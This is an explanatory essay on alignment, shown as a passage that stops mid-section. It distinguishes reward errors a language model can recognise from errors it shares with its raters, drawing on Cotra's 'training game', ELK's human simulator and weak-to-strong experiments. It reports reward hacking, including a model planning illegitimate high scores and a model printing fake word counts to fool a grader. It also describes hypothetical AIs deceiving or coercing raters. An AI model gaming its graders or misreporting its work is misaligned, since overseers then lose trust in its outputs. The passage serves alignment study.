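# Reward errors a model can recognise and reward errors it cannot: what each teaches

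## What a wrong reward is, and what it means for a model to know it is wrong

A reward error is a mistake in the scores that developers use to train an AI model. Language models learn much of their behaviour by writing answers and receiving a score for each, and the person or program scoring them sometimes gives a bad answer a high score or a good answer a low one. In some of these cases the model has enough information to tell that the score is wrong. In others it shares the labeller's false belief, and nobody notices the error. One argument in AI safety is that errors a model can recognise teach it to aim for whatever its grader rewards, while errors it shares mostly leave its goals unchanged. Testing that claim requires careful definitions, because researchers use both "wrong reward" and "the model knows" in several senses.

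### Reward, grader and goal

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue documents, and a model fresh from that stage does not really answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about senators, executive orders and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

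Lambert divides this later training into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict people's choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem against an answer key, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert says that the reward in preference tuning is at best a proxy for what developers want.

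Preference tuning and verifiable rewards run on much the same loop. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, describe a common version. The model, which the technical literature calls the policy, writes several answers to one question. The grader gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The algorithm then works out how far each answer did better or worse than its group:

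advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and two get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.73 for each of the two answers and about −0.58 for each of the six. Training then makes answers like the two more likely and answers like the six less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation is the same whether or not the two answers were rewarded correctly.

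The reward is a number, and the grader is whatever assigns it: a human rater, a reward model, a test suite or another AI model. The goal is a property of the trained network, and nobody writes it in directly. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say a network has goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

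Even a flawless reward does not determine which goal a model learns. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* explains such results by arguing that reward strengthens whichever internal routines were active when it arrived. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish, for example, builds routines for spotting rubbish and putting it away, but not necessarily a desire for reward. Ngo and colleagues suggest, as an unproven heuristic, that a network is more likely, other things equal, to learn the goals that most consistently accompanied reward.

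### Three ways to sort reward errors

A reward error is a reward that departs from what the designers intended to reward in an episode, which is one attempt at one task. Gupta and Joshi point out that this intention already involves a choice. If a model reaches the right number through faulty steps and earns a 1, the reward is an error if the designers wanted valid reasoning, but not if they only wanted the number.

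Reward errors can be false positives, which reward incorrect work, or false negatives, which deny reward to correct work. Graders differ a good deal in which they tend to make. A program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model judging the same set had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Some language-model judges will accept a single colon as an answer. A wrong entry in an answer key causes both kinds of error, because the grader rejects the correct number and rewards the incorrect one.

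Errors also differ in whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on other features of the question or answer, such as the answer's format or whether it contains a certain word. This matters because a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but has no way to target a random one.

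Random errors do less harm than their number suggests, because right answers can still earn more on average than wrong ones. If the false positive rate is *a* and the false negative rate is *b*, a right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong answer earns *a*, so right answers have a lead of 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%, the lead is 0.7, or 70% of what it would be without errors. It disappears when the two rates add up to 100%, and beyond that wrong answers earn more. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces the lead to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%.

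Egashira and colleagues tested systematic reward errors by deliberately adding them to a perfect checker for decimal sums. When the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, still got most sums right, and stopped improving too early. When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number where the output should be. Its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with the unaltered checker.

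Nothing in that second result requires the models to have recognised the grader's flaw. The models were small, some of their answers happened to contain the word, and training reinforced those answers because they scored well. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about reward hacking, the practice of getting a high reward by means the designers did not intend. A model may mark every difficult test as one to skip, out of a narrow habit, without ever reasoning about how it earns its reward. So "systematic" describes the grader's mistakes, and whether training can exploit them depends on how often the model happens to produce answers that trigger them. The remaining way to sort errors is by what the model could tell about them, which is a separate question.

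A reward error is recognisable if the model could identify it as wrong from what it knows during the episode. For example, a model summarising a long report looks for a lively quotation from its author, finds none and makes one up. The rater doesn't check the quotation and gives the summary full marks. Because the model had the whole report, it can tell that the marks are undeserved.

A shared error is one that the model cannot detect because it holds the same false belief as the rater. For example, a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. The museum ended its Monday hours last spring, but the model's training text predates the change and the rater hasn't heard about it. The model answers yes and the rater approves. The model cannot distinguish this episode from one in which an honest answer earned a correct reward.

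| What happens | Direction | Pattern | Can the model tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater approves a quotation that the model made up | Wrong work rewarded | Systematic, if the rater never checks quotations | Yes: recognisable |
| Rater and model both believe a museum's old opening hours | Wrong work rewarded | Systematic | No: shared |
| A checker refuses "0.5" because the key has "1/2" | Right work refused | Systematic | Yes, if it knows how the checker compares answers |
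| A software fault flips one score in fifty | Either | Random | Not before the score arrives |

Shared errors, like the one in the museum row, are often fully systematic, because a false belief produces the same wrong label every time. But the model holds that belief too, so it cannot tell that the label is wrong. Whether an error is recognisable also depends on the model. With the same museum question and the same rater, a model with newer training text could recognise the error. Some errors fall into neither class, because the model has no belief about the matter, true or false.

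### Degrees of knowing

For a long time, researchers hardly asked what a model knew about its rewards. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI models, contrasts today's systems with an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the score. Language models can describe in some detail what their designers want. How much of this knowledge they draw on in a given episode varies, and researchers look for evidence of it in different places.

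The plainest evidence that a model knows a reward is wrong is its own statement, either in the reasoning it writes before its answer or in reply to a direct question. METR found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had planned to get a high score on a programming task by illegitimate means. When METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks where it had done something similar, o3 reliably judged that its actions matched what the user wanted, so a model can know that a reward is wrong on one task and not on another.

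A model that earns reward by looking good has a reason to deny misbehaviour when asked about it directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes having the model write a second text, after its main answer, about whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. In tests built to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess it in only 4.4% of cases. Nearly all of these were cases where the model did not know it was wrong, because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which calls the work a proof of concept.

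A confession also comes after the answer has been written. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its private reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it would approximate. It then printed "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences as though it had counted. Asked afterwards, it admitted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. OpenAI treats the labels as an attempt to trick the grader, but the model only had a doubt while writing and became surer when it looked again. Whether a reward error counts as recognisable depends on what the model knows while it is writing.

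Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes a real case of a wrong label in training. The answer to a geometry problem was 24, but the label rewarded 48. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly worked out 24 but then wrote 48. It complained that it kept doing this by accident, and at one point wrote that a demon had possessed it. Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active while the model read the problem, and concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The model knew the right answer, but nothing in the published excerpt suggests it knew why it kept writing 48, and the excerpt never mentions a grader. Knowing the right answer is separate from knowing which answer the grader will reward, and a model needs to know both before it can choose between them.

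A network can also contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half did, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with a single edit to the meaning. The model answered yes every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, and tested it on forms of argument it had not seen in training. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, the probe ranked the valid one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate program that used only the text scored 64%, so the wording alone does not explain the probe's result.

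Most of this knowledge was still present in the model's output scores. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the arguments correctly 89% of the time, but the score for "yes" was so much higher overall that the model answered "yes" even to the worst arguments. When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off between the two answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They distinguish this from true concealment, where a probe finds the verdict but the output scores show no sign of it, and from absence, where there is no verdict to find. On a maze task with paths too long for the model to follow, both the probe and the scores stayed close to chance, as expected when the knowledge is absent.

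Researchers have not settled how much of a model's knowledge is hidden in the stricter sense. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts knowledge as hidden only if some reading of the internal activity ranks answers more accurately than any reading of the visible word probabilities. According to Villuri and colleagues, that work found a relative gap of 40% on factual questions. In their own logic task, the probe's lead over the output scores was small and almost disappeared in a larger model. They also warn that ten surface features of the text can match a probe when models write free-form answers. Moreover, a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something and watch the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues do this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles until it believes a chosen claim, in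 their case one about what the grader rewards. They chose this method partly because a model can act on such a belief without stating it.

In the remaining cases, the model is only somewhat confident. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to a claim being false. If it always gives its likelier answer, it will answer "false" just as flatly as it would at 95%, so a single reply doesn't reveal its confidence. Researchers can recover the probability by reading it directly, if they have access, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. They still have to check the figure against the facts, since the model that always said yes shows how strongly a built-in bias can override the evidence. If the 60% is accurate, the model would be right in about 60 of 100 such disagreements with a grader and wrong in the other 40.

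## The argument that recognisable errors teach a model to follow its grader

The distinction between recognisable and shared errors matters because of an argument about which goals training favours. The argument comes partly from *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict ratings as accurately as it can will learn these errors too, because a theory of how raters behave predicts their scores better than a theory of what they want. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the reward humans assign would kill them.

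*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a long written dialogue about the item. Eli Tyre, rereading the list, could not see why predictable mistakes should be fatal. He reasoned that if ratings are wrong in some places, people lose something of value there, which is bad but not the end of the world. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that a reward can safely be a little off as long as it is roughly right everywhere. He thought human ratings were wildly off in many situations, and that a system searching hard for high ratings would find those situations.

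His examples are everyday ones, some quoted from memory. Queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, so a visitor who rates the day that evening is rating his memory of it, not the day he had. In Tyre's own example, he decided at twenty to track how many pages he read per day, and he drifted towards lighter books.

Tyre also described how feedback makes raters' mistakes worse. A rater catches some of a model's misrepresentations and misses others. Training suppresses the ones the rater catches and strengthens the rest, so over many rounds accidental misstatements can grow into skilled deception. Having people score a fixed set of examples in advance doesn't help much, because developers then train a reward model on those scores and the AI learns to exploit the reward model instead. Wentworth agreed that this was a lethal problem but thought it was not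 quite the one in item 20.

### What the model understands and what it aims at

Tyre imagined giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, such as picnics and rainy days with a book, and asked whether it would learn a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth thought this conflated two questions, whether the AI thinks with something like the human concept and whether its planning aims at that concept. He guessed that the answer to the first was yes, even without labelled examples, and that the answer to the second was no. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky would answer no to both, which would make the problem even harder.

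The AI also has a concept of the rating process, meaning whatever turns its behaviour into a score. Aiming at happiness and aiming at ratings usually lead to the same action. When they differ, the action that raters like gets the higher score, so an AI that aims at ratings scores higher than one that aims at happiness. Tyre restated Wentworth's argument as a sequence in which the AI learns a reasonable concept of happiness, also learns to predict the ratings, and ends up motivated by the ratings. Wentworth said this was exactly right. Similarly, a question-answering model can fit its labels either by reporting the truth or by predicting what the labeller will say.

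This argument requires the model to understand people fairly well, because it can pursue high ratings over what people want only if it can tell the two apart. When the rater and the model share a false belief, both goals lead to the same answer, so the reward cannot favour either. The pressure to pursue ratings therefore comes from errors the model can recognise.

This goes a step beyond item 20. As Wentworth noted, Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if an AI optimises hard for human ratings, and the claim would still hold if training on labelled examples simply worked. Reward errors bear on the separate question of whether training produces an AI that aims at ratings.

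Wentworth worries about what such an AI would do once it has more room to act. During a simulated test, it might have the chance to lock people into mechanical suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button. It declines because the real raters watching the test would mark it down. Outside the simulation, it would use the suits because they would force the real raters to approve. The AI need not have planned beyond the current episode or set out to deceive anyone, since in both settings it does whatever gets a high rating from the real raters.

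### Raters who know everything the model knows

Tyre asked whether the problem would go away if the raters were omniscient. Wentworth replied that it roughly would, because high ratings and happy people would always go together during training. But the goals of getting high ratings and making people happy would both fit the rewards perfectly, so which one the model learned would depend on something else, such as which is simpler. The model might still behave badly later, in situations where high ratings and happy people no longer go together.

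Omniscience is a demanding condition, so Tyre tried a weaker one. Suppose researchers had completely solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal everything it knows. The raters would still be ignorant of many things, but they would know everything the model knew, so no recognisable errors would remain. Would the ratings then be safe?

Wentworth's answer was "maybe". He thought that anyone who could read a model so completely should set its goal directly rather than nudge it with ratings. He also thought training could still go wrong, because raters who can see all of a model's thoughts learn nothing about what it never thinks about. Training might discourage the model from considering effects of its plans that people would dislike, since a plan looks better to raters when nobody has thought about its drawbacks. It might also select fixed habits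 that fool the raters without the model ever reasoning about them.

The last possibility has already occurred on a small scale, in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with the word "python". The error there was neither shared nor recognised, but the model still learned to exploit it. Removing recognisable errors would therefore remove one source of pressure to follow the grader, but the model could still learn to exploit errors that the raters overlook.

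### Informed oversight and the training game

Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on training models from human feedback, had described a close relative of Tyre's condition in 2016 under the name informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, imagines an overseer B and an agent A. The agent produces an output *y*. The overseer cares about its true value U(*y*) but can only hand out a reward B(*y*). All is well if B(*y*) is an "efficient estimate" of U(*y*) relative to A. One way to write this is:

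E[B(*y*) | what A knows] = E[U(*y*) | what A knows], for every *y* that A could produce

Here E stands for A's expectation. The reward can be wrong, even often, as long as A cannot predict the direction of the error. The output that A expects to earn the most reward is then also the one it expects to be most valuable, so seeking reward and doing the job lead A to the same output. The equation still holds under a shared error, because A expects the output to be good and to be rewarded. It fails under a recognisable error, because A expects a reward for an output it believes to be worthless.

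Arbital's examples show that the obvious remedy, keeping the overseer smarter than the agent, may not be enough, because the agent can think of things while producing its output that never occur to the overseer. Suppose the agent finds one of many possible solutions to a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of it. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the agent's entries, so it cannot tell whether those entries belong to a valid solution. Or suppose the agent draws a picture of a cat that may contain a coded message. If the overseer cannot tell pictures with messages from pictures without them, it has to give them all the same score.

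A commenter on the entry points out that the Sudoku agent can justify its answer by showing the complete grid, and the overseer can easily reward it for doing so. The agent that makes the cat picture has no short way to prove that the picture contains no hidden message. It could prove that the picture does contain one, but an agent that has hidden a message has no reason to supply that proof. Letting the overseer see the agent's reasoning would help in both cases, but the overseer would first have to understand how the agent's mind works, which is close to the knowledge Tyre assumed the raters had.

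*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) applies the same reasoning to an imagined company, Magma, which trains a very capable model called Alex. Magma uses human feedback on a wide range of tasks and takes only the obvious safety precautions. Alex comes to understand its raters about as well as an English student understands how a professor's politics affect essay marks. It then does what Cotra calls "playing the training game". It makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters, and knowingly disregards their intentions whenever following them would reduce its reward.

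Her clearest example is a hypothetical model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for lying about this, or at least softening it, than for saying so. She also expects subtler cases, such as a model that puts its effort into the parts of a job that raters can easily see and measure.

Cotra's condition for safety is that training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would earn more reward. Only then can straightforward honesty do as well as playing the training game. If there are even a few such situations, the highest-reward strategy is to play the training game and watch for them. Hiring more thoughtful raters removes some of these situations, but it also gives Alex a reason to study their blind spots. Even if the two strategies tie, Cotra suspects that the training game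 is the more likely outcome, though she doesn't argue for that in the essay.

### Counting the difference

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of error affect the totals. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 episodes, and in each one the grader gives 1 for an answer it approves and 0 for any other. In 940 episodes, the model knows the right answer and the grader judges correctly. The other 60 contain reward errors. In 40 of these, the model and the grader hold the same false belief. In the remaining 20, the model knows the right answer but also knows that the grader will reject it and approve a particular wrong one.

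| Episodes | Number | Reward for answering what the model believes | Reward for answering what the grader will approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader judges correctly | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Shared error | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recognisable error | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 |

The recognisable errors account for the whole difference of 20 in reward between the two policies, even though there are twice as many shared errors. The policy that earns more reward is also less accurate, with 940 right answers against 960 for the policy of answering according to the model's beliefs.

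Now suppose the model learns from further reading that it was wrong in 10 of the 40 shared cases. The grader learns nothing, so it makes as many mistakes as before. But the model now earns 970 by saying what it believes, and still earns 1,000 by saying what the grader will approve.

Real graders are less predictable than this, so a graded version is more useful. Let *p*ᵢ(*a*) be the probability that the grader approves answer *a* in episode *i*. Let *b*ᵢ be the answer the model believes to be right and *g*ᵢ the answer it expects the grader to like best. The expected difference in reward between the two policies is:

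difference = Σ [*p*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ)], summed over the episodes in which *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ differ

In the all-or-nothing example, the sum has 20 terms of 1 each. Suppose instead that in 12 of those episodes the grader approves the wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, while in the other 8 the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The difference is then 12 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.1 = 10.4, about half the original 20. A term can be negative if the model misjudges the grader's preferences, so a model that tries to please the grader may earn less than an honest one.

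The formula does not include the model's confidence in its own belief. If the model always gives the answer it thinks is more likely, it loses the same amount of reward by disagreeing with the grader whether it was 60% or 95% sure. The sum also includes disagreements in which the grader is right. In those episodes the reward is correct, so deferring to the grader gives the model both the true answer and the higher score. A model that treats the grader's opinion as evidence would sometimes defer because it thought the grader was right, which makes it harder to tell from its behaviour whether its goal is the truth or the score.

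### Other lessons from the same reward

A difference of 20 in the totals shows which answers training favours in those episodes, but a model could learn to give those answers for several reasons. If the argument is right, the model that earned full marks for a summary with a made-up quotation learns to write whatever raters will approve. But it might instead learn a narrow exception, inventing quotations when a report has no good ones and staying honest everywhere else.

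The model might also reinterpret its instructions. If raters keep approving made-up quotations, it might conclude that "summary" in this setting means lively copy in which quotations are only illustrative. It would still be trying to do what its designers want, but its belief about what they want would have changed.

A more worrying possibility is that the model, having written a quotation it recognised as false, learns to see itself as the sort of writer who makes things up. It could then make things up in work that has nothing to do with summaries or raters.

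Finally, the reward could change what the model believes. In Anthropic's geometry case, Claude Opus 4.6 could still work out the right answer. If training had also damaged that ability, the model would have come to believe the incorrect label and could no longer have recognised the error.

All of these lessons earn the same marks on the original summary, but later behaviour might distinguish them. Suppose someone tells the model that raters now check quotations against the source. A model that follows its grader should stop inventing quotations, while one with a narrow habit may continue. A model that had reinterpreted its instructions should stop once it learns that quotations must be real, whether or not anyone checks them. A model that sees itself as a cheat may start cutting corners in its code, and one whose beliefs have changed will insist that the quotation is genuine.

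### Whether the extra reward reaches the model's goals

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a difficulty for this argument. If reward only strengthens the routines that earned it, a higher reward for some answer has no effect until the model writes that answer. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question whose reward is wrong in a way it can recognise. If all eight are honest, they all get 0 and training changes nothing. If just one is the dishonest answer that the grader rewards, training strongly reinforces it, with an advantage of about +2.65 compared with about −0.38 for each honest answer.

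Cotra allows for this. When she says that Alex has an incentive to play the training game, she means only that doing so would earn more reward than the alternatives. She separately believes that training would find this strategy, because Alex is a creative planner that understands its raters well enough to predict what they will reward. METR's tests of o3 suggest that current models sometimes try this strategy.

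In such a case, the effect of the reward depends on how the model arrived at the answer. If the model reasoned about the grader before writing, training reinforces that reasoning. If the answer came from a habit or from chance, training reinforces the habit or the words themselves. Turner's point therefore weakens the argument only for models that don't already think about their graders.

Tyre's own doubt was that simple rules such as "don't hurt the humans" should take hold early in training, before an AI has a detailed picture of the rating process, and that something of them might survive. Wentworth replied by separating urges, which are fixed responses to particular situations, from general reasoning, in which an AI uses its model of the world to plan towards a goal. He thinks an AI is general mainly to the extent that it relies on such reasoning, and he expects AIs to be less driven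 by urges than people are, partly because developers may keep training an AI well after it becomes very capable. He admitted that more of the urges could survive if the decisive jump in capability came after training, for instance through better prompting.

Tyre was only partly persuaded. He thought GPT-4 was fairly general but probably closer to a set of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner with a goal. But he also saw that an AI relying on early rules might learn them too narrowly. It might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives, for example, and see nothing wrong with using birch-handled ones. The rules have to generalise far enough to cover new situations, but not so far that the AI replaces them all with a model of the raters who taught them.

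Cotra accepts that a drive to help people would have raised Alex's reward early on. Once Alex understands its raters, though, acting on that drive in the straightforward way lowers its reward, so training keeps pushing it to give up the goal or at least to stop acting on it. In a footnote, she allows that training might instead get stuck at the benevolent strategy. She thinks it unwise to count on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a transformative AI but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earned more reward. Alex might also keep its good intentions and play the training game to serve them, in which case its behaviour during training would look the same.

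The intended goal earns full reward in 980 of the 1,000 episodes, so all the pressure against it comes from the other 20. Ngo and colleagues' heuristic is that networks tend to learn the goals that most consistently accompany reward. This favours following the grader, but only by 100% to 98%, and the heuristic doesn't specify how large a gap is needed to displace an established goal. A model that kept the intended goal and learned a handful of narrow exceptions to it would recover the missing 20 points just as well as one that followed the grader.

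Neural networks also tolerate a lot of mislabelling. Researchers have trained networks to read handwritten digits with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and they still performed well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. That evidence suggests that a few per cent of bad ratings would lower accuracy slightly and do no worse harm.

Yudkowsky answers this in item 20 itself, where he specifies that the errors are predictable. In the digit experiments, the correct label remains the most likely one for each image, so a network that always gives its best guess will usually be right. But on some kinds of question, most human raters favour the same wrong answer, and more data of that sort only teaches the network that answer more firmly.

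This reply shows that networks can learn their raters' errors, but the argument needs more than that. A digit classifier learns what to call a 7 from the labels and has no representation of the person who wrote them, so it cannot treat the truth and the labeller's opinion as separate targets. A language model has knowledge from pretraining and may be able to, so the digit experiments are weak evidence for or against any claim about its goals.

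Another objection is that many bad goals never conflict with reward. Cotra points out that an AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants to make paperclips would behave identically in training if both had decided to play the training game. Correcting the ratings would not remove the paperclip-maker, because it would give whatever answers the corrected ratings rewarded. Wentworth similarly concedes that even perfect scores from omniscient raters would not determine the model's goal.

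So an error-free reward would not guarantee a good goal, but it would remove a disadvantage. A recognisable error rewards the model for departing from what its designers intended, whereas with a correct reward, other influences determine which goal the model develops. Some of those influences may favour a good goal. Cotra grants that a drive to help is potentially more likely to develop than a random goal, because it is useful early in training, though she doesn't expect it to prevail by default.

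Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he thinks the existing arguments make it plausible enough to be worth working to prevent. One reason for his doubt is that companies were then using reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He expects training on such tasks to teach models to grab short-term reward rather than to develop the ambitious long-range goals that would make seizing power worthwhile.

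The argument about recognisable errors predicts something close to a model that grabs short-term reward, so Shah's view conflicts less with that argument than with the conclusions others draw from it. The AI in Wentworth's story of the mechanical suits doesn't need a long-range goal. An AI that cared only about its rating in the current episode would still take control of the raters if it could do so before the episode ended. Shah accepts that there is some risk when AIs first become powerful enough to take over, because they may then behave in ways they never did before. But he expects people to see the problems coming and thinks researchers can already work on underlying problems such as how to oversee systems that know more than their overseers.

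## Strong models trained on a weaker labeller's answers

The choice between reporting the truth and predicting the labeller's answer is easiest to study in a model that only answers questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. In 2023, two other teams ran experiments close to this case on language models much weaker than today's.

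### A vault and two reporters

In the thought experiment, an AI system called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage. A sequence that lets a thief leave with the diamond while the camera still shows it on its pedestal would get an excellent rating.

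The predictor has to represent such a trick internally to predict what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple break-ins they fully understand, and hope it will also answer honestly about break-ins they don't understand.

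Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and reports whether they are inside the vault or in the robber's bag. The "human simulator" uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

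Suppose that every label is what a person watching the footage would say, and that training penalises any answer that differs from its label. The simulator is never penalised, because it reproduces the labels by construction. The translator is penalised whenever the predictor's answer differs from the person's, so training favours the simulator in those cases.

| What happened | Label | Translator | Simulator |
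|---|---|---|---|
| The theft fails and everyone can see it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, and the predictor knows | Safe | Gone | Safe |
| A thief swapped in a perfect copy long ago, and neither the person nor the predictor has any sign of it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The diamond is safe, but the predictor mistakenly infers a theft | Safe | Gone | Safe |

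The tampered camera produces an error the model can recognise. The translator gives the true answer and is penalised for it, so it can no longer fit every label, while the simulator still can. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post explaining the report, makes the same point with a list of answers that a trainer has marked right or wrong. If the trainer marks one answer wrongly and the AI notices, the list no longer fits the rule "tell the truth" but still fits the rule "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

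The perfect copy produces a shared error. By definition, the translator reports what the predictor believes, which in this case is false. It therefore gives the same wrong answer as the person and incurs no penalty, so the label is no evidence against the translator.

When the predictor wrongly infers a theft, the person's label is correct, but training still penalises the translator for reporting what the predictor inferred. Disagreements in which the person is right therefore also favour the simulator.

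The table also simplifies by allowing only two answers. If the reporter had to match the person's stated probability that the diamond was safe, a predictor that answered 90% would score worse than a simulator that copied the person's 99%, even though both answers mean the diamond is probably safe. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, which would remove many of these small differences in score.

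### How many errors the honest reporter can survive

One recognisable error rules out the translator only if training demands a perfect fit. Real training also favours some solutions over others for reasons unrelated to the labels. Christiano and colleagues represent this by adding a second penalty, for instance on the reporter's complexity *C*, with a weight λ. Suppose *k* of *n* labels contradict the predictor. The totals are then:

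translator: *k*/*n* + λ*C*(translator)

simulator: λ*C*(simulator)

The translator has the lower total if *k*/*n* is less than λ[*C*(simulator) − *C*(translator)]. If the right-hand side were 0.001, the translator would have the lower total as long as there were fewer than 1,000 recognisable errors in a million labels. Shared errors don't count towards *k*, so no number of them would change this.

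Christiano and colleagues expect such a margin to exist if training favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect. They reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. To lower the error rate, they propose having a second AI point out how a person might have been fooled, so that the person gives no label when in doubt. They also suggest that developers look for the few labels with an outsized influence on the reporter and recheck them.

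They think bad labels are a smaller obstacle than the tie that remains when the labels are perfect, because the right-hand side of the inequality could be negative. If the predictor reasons about individual atoms, the translator needs a description of which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. That description could be more complicated than a working model of how people interpret footage, and training would then favour the simulator even if every label were correct. They say Yudkowsky puts more weight on the bad labels.

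Better-informed labels can also penalise a reporter that predicts what people watching the vault would say. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, deliberately fools the people watching, and then labels the episode herself. But Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that would avoid the penalty by simulating an unusually thorough person. If the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them, the simulated person would check all hundred and agree with her label. This reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

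If training does produce the simulator, the search for highly rated plans will again favour plans that fool the camera. The reporter doesn't have to want approval for this to happen, because it only computes what a person would say.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The thought experiment shows which reporter fits the labels best, but training on limited data may not find the best fit. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human labeller. They finetuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then finetuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they finetuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the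 student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (best − supervisor)

In a small experiment on images, AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, classified 56.6% of images correctly. A stronger network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 points, or 41.5%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the network trained on correct labels, whereas a network that copied AlexNet perfectly would have recovered none of it.

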